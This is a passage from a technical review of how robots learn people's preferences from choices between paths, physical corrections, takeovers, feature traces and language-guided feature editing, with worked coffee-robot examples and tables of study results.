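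However, faster trips do not prove that the robot's paths matched people's preferences better. The program starts with all rules at full strength and can only relax them, so accepting alternatives will usually make the robot faster. One exception is a path that takes longer and crosses an avoid zone but follows a road the user drew. The study had no independent measure of what participants wanted. The closest measure was their own rating of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour, and the average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout the session. The screen also showed each path's travel time, which may have led participants to give time more weight than they would in a real factory.

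Entropy measures how many real options the robot has at each point on the map, so higher entropy means less predictable movement. If four moves from a point have the same cost, the entropy is 2 bits. If a one-way road through that point halves the cost of driving on, doubles the cost of leaving the road and rules out turning back, the entropy falls to about 1.25 bits. After users made their choices, entropy was significantly higher than with the rules as drawn. Wilde and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for faster trips, but it matters because predictability is one of the main reasons for having traffic rules. The measure comes from the map alone, so it is unclear whether people working near the robot would notice the difference.

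Participants gave the interface a mean usability score of 69 out of 100, compared with an average of 75 for graphical interfaces in a large collection of earlier tests. Two very low scores pulled the mean down, and the median was 75. Almost half the participants wanted to change their rules while choosing between paths, which suggests they had not foreseen how the rules would affect the robot. Some were frustrated at having to choose between two bad paths. Others rejected a path because it broke one important rule and one minor one, although they would have accepted breaking the minor rule alone. The program can infer from such a rejection only that the two penalties together outweigh the time saved.

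The participants were also unusual for "non-expert" users. Twenty-four of the 31 belonged to the university's engineering faculty, and 22 had a graduate degree or were studying for one. Factory staff, who would be affected by the results, might draw different rules.

### When an answer is wrong

The program in this study treated every answer from the user as correct. Suppose the true weight on the avoid zone is 6, but the user accidentally refuses a shortcut that crosses 4 edges and saves 30 seconds. The program then sets the weight's lower bound to 7.5, which permanently rules out the correct value. If another shortcut crosses 2 edges and saves 14 seconds, the program predicts a refusal and never presents it, although the user would accept.

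Four of the 31 participants contradicted themselves, so no set of weights fitted all of their answers. More participants may have made mistakes, because a mistake like the one above does not always produce a contradiction.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) replace the strict inequalities with probabilities in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*. They assume that each answer agrees with the user's true weights with probability p, where p > ½. The program then assigns a probability to each equivalence region and updates it with Bayes' rule. The likelihood of an answer is p for a region where every weight agrees with it, 1 − p where every weight disagrees, and ½ where some agree and others disagree.

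Suppose a trip has three possible routes. The route around the avoid zone takes 60 seconds. Cutting the corner crosses 2 edges and takes 46 seconds, and going straight through crosses 6 edges and takes 30 seconds. Going straight through is best for weights below 4, cutting the corner for weights from 4 to 7, and going around for weights above 7. The user's weight is 6, so cutting the corner is best for them, but their first answer is a mistake. The table shows the probability of each region with p = 0.9.

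| Answer | Straight through is best | Cutting the corner is best | Going around is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| "Around" over "corner" (a mistake) | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| "Corner" over "around" | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| "Corner" over "straight through" | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| "Corner" over "around" again | 9% | 82% | 9% |

The second answer exactly cancels the mistake, and two more correct answers put the right route clearly ahead of the others. With strict inequalities, the first answer would have eliminated that route, and the program would never have shown it again. Tolerating mistakes in this way requires extra questions, some of them repeats.

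The researchers prove that the probability of the correct region approaches 1 if the questions keep testing the best path against all its rivals. The proof does not establish how long this takes. Even counting the regions is computationally intractable in general, so the program works with a sample of them. It chooses the question that should remove the most probability from whole regions. Sadigh and colleagues' volume removal method instead measures the volume of weights removed. Because the regions vary greatly in size, an answer can remove a large volume of weights while hardly changing which paths are likely.

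In simulations, the new method converged on the right path within 30 questions in 70 percent of trials, compared with 40 percent for volume removal. The simulated users in these trials answered correctly about 90 percent of the time. In a second test, with accuracy fixed at 80 percent, the figures fell to 42 and 20 percent. Misjudging the user's accuracy by 10 percentage points made little difference, but low accuracy hindered learning. With 52 weights to learn and users who were right 70 percent of the time, the program made little progress in 20 questions. People drew the rules for these tests, but a computer generated all the answers, so the tests do not show how well the method would work with the mistakes real people make.

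In the standard noisy choice model, the right β depends on the scale of the costs, and the researchers had to set it by hand for each scenario. Using the same p for every question avoids this, but it assumes that an answer about two nearly identical paths is as reliable as an answer about two very different ones. Some apparent mistakes also have good reasons. A warehouse manager may want different routes on different weekdays, and the answers will seem inconsistent if the program has no feature for the day.

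### Rules to keep and rules to edit

Trading rules for time makes sense only if the rules are optional, so the Waterloo researchers exclude mandatory ones, such as safety regulations, which would have to remain hard constraints. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) instead write traffic rules for cars in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how quantities such as speed and distance change over time. People's choices between pairs of drives set weights that affect how the car satisfies the rules, and the method guarantees that it still satisfies them. In a pilot study with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, the method captured people's preferences about as well as existing methods, and did notably better when safety was taken into account.

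People want to change optional rules once they see what the robot does. In his doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (2020), Wilde proposes letting users edit their rules between questions. They would not have to start again, because the program can recalculate what each earlier answer implies under the new rules. For example, if a user shrinks the avoid zone so that the accepted 30-second shortcut crosses 3 of its edges instead of 4, the same answer implies a weight of at most 10 instead of 7.5.

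Wilde's proposal would also let users redraw part of a path when they dislike both options, an idea the group had explored separately in work on corrections. If no weights on the existing rules could explain the redrawn path, for example because the user steered the robot around a spot that no rule covers, the program would have to suggest a new rule for the user to accept or reject. The thesis leaves this combined system for future work, so it is not known whether people would find the suggested rules helpful.

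## Learning from corrections to the robot's motion

Someone who dislikes both paths in a preference query can often see how to fix one of them. A correction lets them do that directly, by changing the motion the robot has proposed or is already carrying out. The robot then adjusts its weights so that the changed motion scores better than the original.

### An improvement is enough

A demonstration should be close to the best trajectory, which is hard to achieve when moving a robot arm. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) use a form of coactive learning that only requires the user to make the robot's trajectory somewhat better. They compare this to using a search engine, where clicking on a better result than the top one is much easier than finding the best page for a query.

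Their robot was a two-armed Baxter at a grocery checkout. It sampled trajectories with a standard planner, ranked them by its current weights and showed them in a simulator. The user could go down the list and click on the first trajectory that was better than the top one. They could also shift one point of the trajectory by moving the robot's real arm, which supports its own weight and so moves easily. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to household tasks with a PR2, another two-armed robot. The PR2's hardware does not allow users to guide the arm this way, so they dragged the point on a screen.

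Either way, the robot ends up with two trajectories, its own (ξ) and the improved one (ξ̄). It compares their features and updates its weights:

w ← w − η [φ(ξ̄) − φ(ξ)]

The step size η sets how strongly the robot reacts to one correction. If the correction increased a feature, the person evidently minds that feature less than the robot thought, so the robot lowers its weight. The robot raises the weight of any feature that the correction decreased.

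Jain and colleagues prove that these small improvements are enough in the long run. The proof assumes that each correction removes, on average, at least a fraction α of the regret, the robot's extra cost compared with the best trajectory. After T corrections, the average regret is then at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

Here ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector and R is an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors. Quadrupling the number of corrections halves the limit. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has a laptop weight of 10, so the direct route A has a cost of 9.0, the detour B 2.5 and the wide detour C 2.2. Correcting A to B lowers the cost by 6.5 out of a possible 6.8, so α is 0.96. A smaller correction that adds 0.05 to the length and takes 0.1 off the closeness lowers the cost by only 0.95. α is then 0.14, and the limit is about seven times as high as with the correction to B.

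The proof uses the dot product of the learned weights and the true ones to measure how well they agree. Each correction raises the dot product by exactly the amount the user improved the trajectory. The robot always proposes the trajectory it rates best, so it never rates the corrected trajectory higher than its own. This keeps the length of the learned weight vector from growing faster than √T, where T is the number of corrections. The total improvement therefore grows no faster than √T either, and the average improvement per correction shrinks. In practice, the robot rates only a sample of trajectories, so a user who moves the arm by hand may create one that the robot would have rated higher than its own. The proof does not strictly cover that case.

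Occasional bad corrections do no lasting harm, because the assumption concerns the average. But if corrections consistently fall short of the fraction α, the limit gains an extra term that does not shrink with time.

To test the method, the researchers had experts rate 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5, across 16 checkout tasks and 35 household tasks. For each method, the table shows the rating of its top-ranked trajectory as a share of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

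| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Preferences coded by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learning that treats every correction as the best trajectory | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Planner without preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The third method received the same kind of feedback as coactive learning but did much worse, because it treated each small improvement as the ideal and so collected contradictory examples.

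How far a correction carries over to other tasks depends on the features. Jain and colleagues described objects by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, liquid and electronic, and learned weights for pairs of properties. Someone who moves a glass of water away from a laptop changes the weights for liquids near electronics, which also affects how the robot carries coffee past a phone. The researchers supplied the properties, so the robot did not have to recognise them. Robots that had already received feedback on similar tasks initially did better on new ones, but robots without that feedback eventually caught up.

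Five students then trained the Baxter on ten checkout tasks, continuing with each task until they were satisfied. On average they re-ranked trajectories three times and moved the arm twice per task, which took 5.5 minutes. They moved the arm more often on difficult tasks, where they needed to fix a particular point precisely. They rated their own results 3.8 out of 5 on average. Two of the five rated the motions that others had trained higher than their own, so the training may have captured what most people want better than what each person wanted. Only two people trained the PR2, because dragging points on the screen required experience with the software.

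### Pushing the arm while it moves

In coactive learning, a correction improves the robot's next attempt, but a person standing beside a robot that is about to spill coffee would prefer to fix the current one. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) showed how a robot can learn from a push in the middle of a task.

Robot arms that work near people often use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if springs tied it to its planned trajectory. A person can push the arm aside, but it returns to the plan when they let go. Someone who wants the cup lower has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the cost function is wrong. While the person is pushing, the robot repeats three steps:

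1. It estimates the whole trajectory the person wants, by spreading the push along the planned one: ξ̄ = ξ + μA⁻¹U. The list U contains the force of the push at the current moment and zeros for every other moment. The matrix A⁻¹ determines how the push spreads to those other moments, and μ how far it moves the trajectory.
2. It updates its weights with the same rule as in coactive learning.
3. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights and follows that one, still as if on springs.

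The researchers derive the update rule from a version of the noisy choice model, in which people usually push towards trajectories that have a low cost and take little effort to reach. They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the robot's initial ones. With some approximations, the most probable weights after a push are those that minimise

w · [φ(ξ̄) − φ(ξ)] + ‖w − w_old‖² / 2η

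The first part is small when the corrected trajectory scores better than the original, and the second when the weights have changed little. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule, which is fast enough to run while the arm moves because the robot keeps only one estimate of the weights instead of a full posterior. But the robot then has no measure of its uncertainty, so it can't determine whether to ask a question.

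Suppose the coffee robot starts with a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on closeness to the laptop, and therefore takes the direct route A. Its owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the robot correctly infers that they want the detour B. Compared with A, the length rises by 0.5 and the closeness falls by 0.7. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

(1, 0.5) − (0.5, −0.7) = (0.5, 1.2)

With these weights, route B has a cost of 0.87, C has 1.10 and A has 1.46, so the robot takes B. Other step sizes would have led to different routes.

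| Step size | Weights after one push (length, laptop) | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.57) | A |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.2) | B |
| 2 | (0, 1.9) | C |

With a step size of 0.1, the owner would have to push the arm three times before the robot switched to B. With a step size of 2, the robot ignores length and takes the wide detour, which the owner didn't ask for.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a seven-joint robot arm carrying a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, participants used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got a motion closer to the desired one than when it used ordinary impedance control. They rated its understanding of the task 5.1 on a seven-point scale when it learned and 1.7 when it did not, but they did not find it more predictable.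 One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

The ordinary controller was a weak baseline because it cannot change its plan. The learning problem was also very simple. Each task had two features, and participants had to correct the weight on only one, after the researchers had shown them the desired motion.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compares a robot that learns weights with a stronger baseline, a robot that bends its current trajectory in the direction of each push and keeps the new shape, but learns no weights. In the comparison, a simulated person wanted to keep a cup away from a laptop. The robot that learned weights avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. The other robot needed more corrections and more force, since each push changed only part of the route. Learned weights also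 apply in places where the person has not corrected the robot. After someone pushes the cup closer to one table, the robot will carry it lower over the next table too.

### Which change did the person intend?

The coffee robot now takes the right route, but it also treats length as half as important as before, which its owner never intended. The owner accepted a longer route because it was the only way to avoid the laptop.

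With only two features, the route depends on the ratio of the laptop weight to the length weight, which is now 2.4. If the robot had changed only the laptop weight, the ratio would be 1.2. Both ratios lead to B on the original desk. On the desk with the moved laptop, however, the robot makes a detour when the ratio is above 2. If the owner's true laptop weight is 1, they would want the arm to go straight there, but the robot that also changed the length weight would make a detour.

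Losey and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which the group first presented in 2018. The robot assumes that each correction concerns a single feature, and it updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. In the coffee example, closeness changed by 0.7 and length by 0.5, so the robot updates only the weight for closeness, and its weights become (1, 1.2). The person can still change several features during a task, but only one at a time.

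Finding the feature that changed the most requires features on comparable scales, so Losey and colleagues normalise theirs. If the coffee robot measured length in units half as long, the change in length would be 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the rule would update the weight on length instead of the weight on the laptop feature.

In simulation, the remedy made no difference when the person's corrections were perfect, but it helped when the person accidentally pulled the cup towards themselves while trying to lower it. They corrected the robot during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated all the weights at once, because they spent less effort undoing what it had learned by accident.

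Results with people were less clear. Twelve participants taught a robot arm to carry a cup at the right height and angle. In one task, only the robot's weight on height was wrong. In the other, its weights on both height and angle were wrong.

| Compared with updating all weights at once | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights overall | No significant difference | Significantly better |
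| Cup angle in the final plan | Better | Better |
| Cup height in the final plan | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

Participants thought that the robot that updated one weight at a time interpreted their corrections better and gave them less to undo. But they did not push it for less time or with less force, and did not feel more successful at teaching it.

The coffee robot example suggests why the one-feature rule can make a simple task harder. Suppose the robot has a third feature, the tilt of the cup, with a weight of 1. If the owner's push also tilts the cup by 0.2, updating every weight lowers the tilt weight to 0.8, while the one-feature rule leaves it unchanged. But if the push tilts the cup by 0.9, tilt becomes the feature that changed most, so the one-feature rule lowers its weight to 0.1 and the robot learns nothing about the laptop. The arm then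 takes the same route and is more likely to spill the coffee. Updating every weight would also have wrongly lowered the tilt weight, but the robot would at least have learned to avoid the laptop. Both rules have to attribute the push to features the robot already has, even if the person's real reason is not among them.

Both rules also treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that this wastes information, because people often need several connected corrections to fix an intricate motion.

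### Guessing the rest of the motion

In Zhang and Dragan's method, the robot guesses the rest of the motion by picking the trajectory closest to the original that passes through the corrected point and keeps the same start and end. The result depends on how the robot measures the distance between trajectories.

Suppose a trajectory has five points and someone moves the middle one 10 centimetres away from a laptop. The table shows how far each point moves under two measures.

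| Measure of change | Start | 2 | 3 | 4 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between matching points | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in velocity | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Jain and colleagues implicitly used the distance measure. It works for trajectories with a few widely spaced points, but on a smooth motion made of many points it produces a sudden jerk that few people would want. The velocity measure spreads the correction evenly in both directions. Bajcsy and colleagues used a similar measure based on acceleration.

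The choice of measure affects the weights because the robot learns from the difference between the two complete trajectories. In the example, the points move 10 centimetres in total under the distance measure and 20 under the velocity measure, so the velocity measure usually leads to a larger update. This fits Zhang and Dragan's finding that measures that spread a correction widely worked best with smaller step sizes.

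They compared the measures in simulated scenes with different numbers of objects. Spreading a correction widely along the trajectory led to faster learning in simple scenes. In crowded scenes, it also moved parts of the trajectory closer to or further from unrelated objects, and the robot drew false conclusions about those objects. Narrower corrections gave the simulated user more control in crowded scenes.

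In a study with the seven-joint arm, 26 students could make up to five corrections with each measure. The velocity measure led to significantly better trajectories in one of two scenes and to a marginally significant improvement in the other. Participants also said that the corrected trajectories were closer to what they had in mind and that the robot's responses were easier to anticipate.

The researchers told half the participants to correct the arm where it was furthest from the desired trajectory and let the others correct it anywhere. Those who chose where to correct got better results, even though they considered their corrections less effective. This supports interfaces that leave the choice to the user. But as in Bajcsy and colleagues' study, everyone had seen the desired trajectory beforehand. People with only a vague idea of what they want may find it harder to identify the right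 point to correct.

### Redrawing a path on a map

If someone redraws a mobile robot's path to avoid a corridor, the robot similarly has to infer whether they object to the exact strip of floor it crossed or to the whole area. The Waterloo group studied this problem in Wilde, Kulić and Smith's *Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices*. The robot proposes a path, and users draw an alternative for the part they dislike or set points the robot should pass through. They don't mark zones in advance, as users of the group's rule-drawing interface do.

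The system divides the map into cells, each with a weight. A weight above 1 discourages the robot from crossing the cell and a weight below 1 encourages it. Further weights apply to types of movement, such as left turns. If a user corrects path P to path Q, the weights must make Q cheaper than P, which gives one inequality per correction. Thousands of weights can satisfy a few inequalities in countless ways, so the program picks the set that minimises

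λ × (squared differences between neighbouring cells) + (1 − λ) × (squared differences from 1)

It similarly keeps the weights for movements close to 1. The first part of the formula spreads each correction to the surrounding area, much as the velocity measure spreads a push along a trajectory. The second part keeps cells neutral unless there is a reason to change them.

Wilde and colleagues tested the system on a map of the Waterloo campus with 2,752 cells. After 20 corrections with λ = 0.5, the robot's paths for its training trips were typically 1 percent worse than the best paths, compared with 9 percent without spreading. Results were also worse with λ = 0.99 than with 0.5, because the program overestimated the size of the areas.

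A separate test compared the system with a cruder rule that doubles the weight of every cell the user avoided and halves the weight of every cell they chose instead. On trips not used in training, the cruder rule's paths were 41 percent worse than the best ones, while the system's were 7 percent worse.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. Some gave corrections that were far from ideal, which hardly affected the results, but every correction improved the path. The system assumes this and has no way of allowing for mistakes, such as when a person redraws a path without noticing that it crosses another area they dislike. The researchers left noisy corrections and a study with people for future work.

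### Path and speed

Someone may be happy with the route a robot takes when carrying a cup but want it to move more slowly past the laptop. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not handle preferences about timing. *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that handles them by learning one set of weights for the path and another for the speed along it.

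The robot first plans the path and then decides how fast to follow each part. If it planned both together, preferences about path and speed would interfere with each other. A reward for high speed would make the robot choose a longer path on which it could go faster, and a reward for being in a certain place would make it linger there to collect more reward.

A correction in this system is a complete new demonstration, which the robot compares with its own trajectory using the same update rule as before. The robot doesn't have to guess the rest of the motion from a single push, but people have to do more. To make this easier, they can demonstrate the path without worrying about speed, then demonstrate the speed while the robot keeps the arm on a straight line. They also only need to guide the robot's hand, since the method ignores how they bend its other joints.

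The 14 people who tested the system taught a seven-joint arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. In the first part of the study they chose their own preferences, which is rare in research on corrections. Some wanted the arm to slow down near the obstacle and others wanted it to speed up. Most were satisfied after one demonstration of the path and one of the speed, and needed no further corrections when the start, goal or obstacle moved. On average, they guided the robot for only 16.5 seconds. The speed results are less informative than the path results. Planning the full speed profile could take three minutes, so the researchers used a simplified version that learned a single preferred speed, which participants could not correct.

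In the second part, participants had to pass the obstacle on the near side, at a distance and high above the table. They rated the learned path higher than two alternatives designed to break one of these rules. This shows that people noticed the violations, but the researchers did not compare the method with another learning method.

The system also shares a problem with hand-written cost functions, because it treats collisions as part of the cost instead of as a hard constraint. Avaei and colleagues found that when people strongly preferred staying close to the obstacle, a path that briefly hit it could have the lowest cost. They could raise the collision weight, but raising it too far interfered with the preferences that people had taught.

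### Takeovers, and what it means to do nothing

A driver who supervises an automated car corrects it by taking the wheel, steering it back to safety and letting go again. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, developed a method that learns from all parts of such a drive:

- While the person leaves the car alone, its actions are good enough.
- When they take over, the car has got into a bad situation.
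- While they are in control, their actions are a nearly ideal way out of it.

The program turns these observations into constraints on a value function, which estimates how well things will go if the car takes a given action in a given situation. After each drive, the program adds the new constraints to the old ones and updates the function. The car should then spend more time in situations where the driver sees no reason to intervene.

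The method is one of several that train a policy, a program that chooses the next action directly from the current situation. In DAgger, an influential earlier technique, an expert gives the right action for every situation the robot gets into, which is tedious and often has to happen after the drive. A later version, HG-DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take over and learns from what they do while in control. Spencer and colleagues' method also learns from the periods when the expert doesn't take over. In tests on a real and a simulated driving task, their car learned from scratch to avoid collisions with about one minute of expert control, not counting the time the expert spent watching.

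The assumption that an untouched motion is only "good enough" is weaker than those behind most other kinds of feedback, and probably more realistic. Suppose the owner with a laptop weight of 10 watches the coffee robot take detour B. They would prefer the wide detour C, but it would lower the cost only from 2.5 to 2.2, which may not be worth getting up for. If the robot took their inaction as proof that B is best, it would conclude that the laptop weight is below 7. If it concludes only that B is acceptable, it will not rule out the correct weight. Even this cautious conclusion requires that the owner was watching and had time to react.

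Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule changes the weights only when the person pushes the robot, because otherwise the features do not change. This avoids false conclusions from inaction but also discards information. For example, an owner who repeatedly lets the arm pass within a few centimetres of a phone probably does not mind.

Learning a value function directly is useful for skills such as high-speed driving, where it would be hard to list all the features that matter. However, an engineer can't then change the behaviour by raising the weight on a single feature, such as the laptop. A person who wants to change it has to intervene again and wait for the program to learn from the intervention.

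## When the robot's list of features is incomplete

If a person cares about something that isn't on the robot's list of features, the robot has no weight for it. The robot still uses the features it has to explain what the person did, so it learns something false.

### A push away from the phone

Suppose the coffee robot has a weight of 1 on length and 2 on closeness to the laptop, so it takes detour B. Someone has left a phone beside the detour, and the robot has no feature for phones. Its owner pushes the cup away from the phone and back towards the laptop, which makes the route 0.2 shorter and raises its closeness to the laptop by 0.3. With a step size of 1, the update rule for corrections adds 0.2 to the length weight and subtracts 0.3 from the laptop weight. The robot still prefers B, so the owner has to push again on the next trip.

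| Pushes away from the phone | Weights (length, laptop) | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | B, past the phone |
| 1 | (1.2, 1.7) | B, past the phone |
| 2 | (1.4, 1.4) | B, past the phone |
| 3 | (1.6, 1.1) | A, past the laptop |

After three pushes the arm avoids the phone, but only because it has learned that the laptop matters less. It now carries the coffee right past the laptop, and if the phone later turns up beside route A, the arm will pass that too. The owner may wrongly think the arm has learned to avoid the phone.

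Keeping a full posterior over the weights instead of a single estimate does not help. The probabilities always add up to one, so when the evidence fits none of the weights well, probability still shifts toward whichever fit least badly.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) describes a similar mistake. A person pushes a robot arm away from their body, and the push also changes the arm's height. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, so it learns to move closer to the table. The researchers recorded single pushes from 12 people and found that even pushes meant to correct a missing feature noticeably changed the known ones. A robot that learned from every push would therefore have learned many preferences that people did not intend to teach it.

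### Checking whether any weights fit

Instead of fixing β, the reliability parameter in the noisy choice model, Bobu and her co-authors estimate it together with the weights:

P(w, β | input) ∝ P(input | w, β) × P(w, β)

If some set of weights explains the input well, a high β fits. If none does, the input looks random whatever the weights are, so only a low β fits and the robot learns little about the weights.

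Suppose the owner guides the arm along a new route, D, to keep the coffee away from the phone. Its length is 1.9 and its closeness to the laptop is 0.4. D is longer than B and passes closer to the laptop, so no positive weights can make it the best route. The robot compares D with A, B and C and considers three laptop weights.

| Probability of each laptop weight | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
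| Before the demonstration | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After it, with β fixed at 2 | 57% | 42% | 0% |
| After it, with β fixed at 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| After it, with β unknown (0, 2 or 10) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

With a fixed β, the robot practically rules out the weight of 10, although the demonstration had nothing to do with the laptop. When β is unknown, the robot assigns an 80 percent probability to β = 0 and hardly changes its probabilities for the weights. The real method also scales every set of weights to the same length, because doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

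This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to react to a push. The researchers' shortcut is to look at how much effort the person wasted:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of values that describe a push, and λ sets how much effort counts. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop, a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is low. For example, if 3 newtons straight down would have been enough, the difference in squares is 7 for a push of 4 newtons and 91 for a push of 10 newtons, which makes the second β̂ one thirteenth of the first.

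The robot compares β̂ with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew. This helps it estimate the probability p that the push concerns a feature on its list, and it scales its update accordingly:

w ← w − η p [φ(ξ̄) − φ(ξ)]

With p = 1 this is the ordinary rule. With p = 0.1, a first push away from the phone would change the coffee robot's weights only from (1, 2) to (1.02, 1.97).

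Twelve people tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the feature they had to correct was missing from the robot's list. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret in those tasks than learning fully from every push, and made no significant difference in the others. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot higher for understanding or completing the task, which makes sense because ignoring a push meant to correct the cup's angle does not straighten the cup.

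The method can also fail to detect that a feature is missing. Pushing the cup from the phone straight towards the laptop is an efficient way to bring it closer to the laptop, so the robot might well conclude that the person wants it there. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found a real case of this when they extended the method to demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They asked 12 people to keep a cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot correctly concluded that none of its weights fitted. From another, some people's routes also stayed well clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred from such a route, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop.

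The robot's β can also be low when no feature is missing. When participants had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the best trajectory under the robot's formula dropped to the table at once. Although the robot had the right feature, its confidence was low after a single demonstration and became reasonably high only with all 12. A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the person found the motion hard to demonstrate, or that the noisy choice model describes people badly. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a more flexible cost function makes a missing feature harder to detect, because it can nearly always fit a few inputs.

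### Teaching the feature by hand

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask a person for it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) introduces a kind of input for this purpose, called a feature trace. The person places the arm where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the phone, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They do this about ten times, from different heights and in different directions.

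Each trace contains many comparisons, because every position on it should have a higher feature value than all the later ones. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 recorded positions, and a trace of that length gives 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410, plus 90 pairs used to treat all the starting points as equal and all the end points as equal. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of costs. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0, and goes back to the push it could not explain to update that weight.

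The researchers themselves first taught a real seven-joint arm six features. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. The exception was the most complicated feature, which penalised collisions with two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. The network also picked up accidental correlations when it received both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave it only one or the other, which still required someone to know which mattered.

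They then compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning that trains a neural network on whole demonstrations. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the ground truth for every amount of data they tried, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded positions. One likely reason is that traces start in bad positions, which good demonstrations never visit.

Because of the pandemic, the 12 participants in the user study, all with technical backgrounds, used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. They gave ten traces for each of three features. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones, and the difference between participants and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though with 12 people a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Rewards built on the participants' features were also more accurate than rewards learned from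 expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the researchers described the features to participants beforehand, whereas people who intervene because something bothers them first have to work out what it is.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) went further and had people teach every feature from scratch before demonstrating the task. This usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

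Traces work best for things a person can show by moving the arm, such as distance. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Tracing can also take a lot of work, since a desk with a laptop, a phone and a tablet could require 30 traces.

### Editing the list with words

A person can say a sentence much faster than they can give ten traces. FLEX, the system from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, edits the feature list after each remark and then re-estimates the weights from demonstrations. Andreea Bobu, now at MIT, led the project, and the paper appeared in October 2026.

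The language model makes up to three kinds of edits, always in the same order. Suppose the robot's list includes closeness to a wooden bowl but no feature for electronics, and its owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

1. ADD checks whether the current features cover the remark. They don't, so the model names a new feature, closeness to the laptop, and writes the code that measures it.
2. GENERALIZE looks for the purpose behind the remark, which is to protect devices from liquid. The model replaces closeness to the laptop with closeness to anything electronic.
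3. MASK goes through the features one at a time and asks whether the task needs each of them. The model removes the bowl.

Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, explained the second step to Chu (2026) in *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*. He said language models learn that "liquids plus devices leads to things not working" from many written accounts of people ruining phones and computers. The model does not have to recognise the devices, because the researchers gave every object a list of properties, and the laptop's included "electronic". A home robot would have to get this information from its cameras.

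The first tests used a small grid on which a robot had to avoid dangers such as hot appliances or lava. The researchers wrote seven scenarios that required different combinations of edits, and compared FLEX with three alternatives. ALGAE, an earlier system, only adds features, while Mask-From-Exhaustive starts with a long list of features and only removes them. The third gets a complete new list from the language model in a single request. All of them used GPT-4o. In the table, 1 is the reward of the best possible trajectory and 0 is the reward of the worst.

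| Edits needed | ALGAE (adds) | Mask-From-Exhaustive (removes) | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

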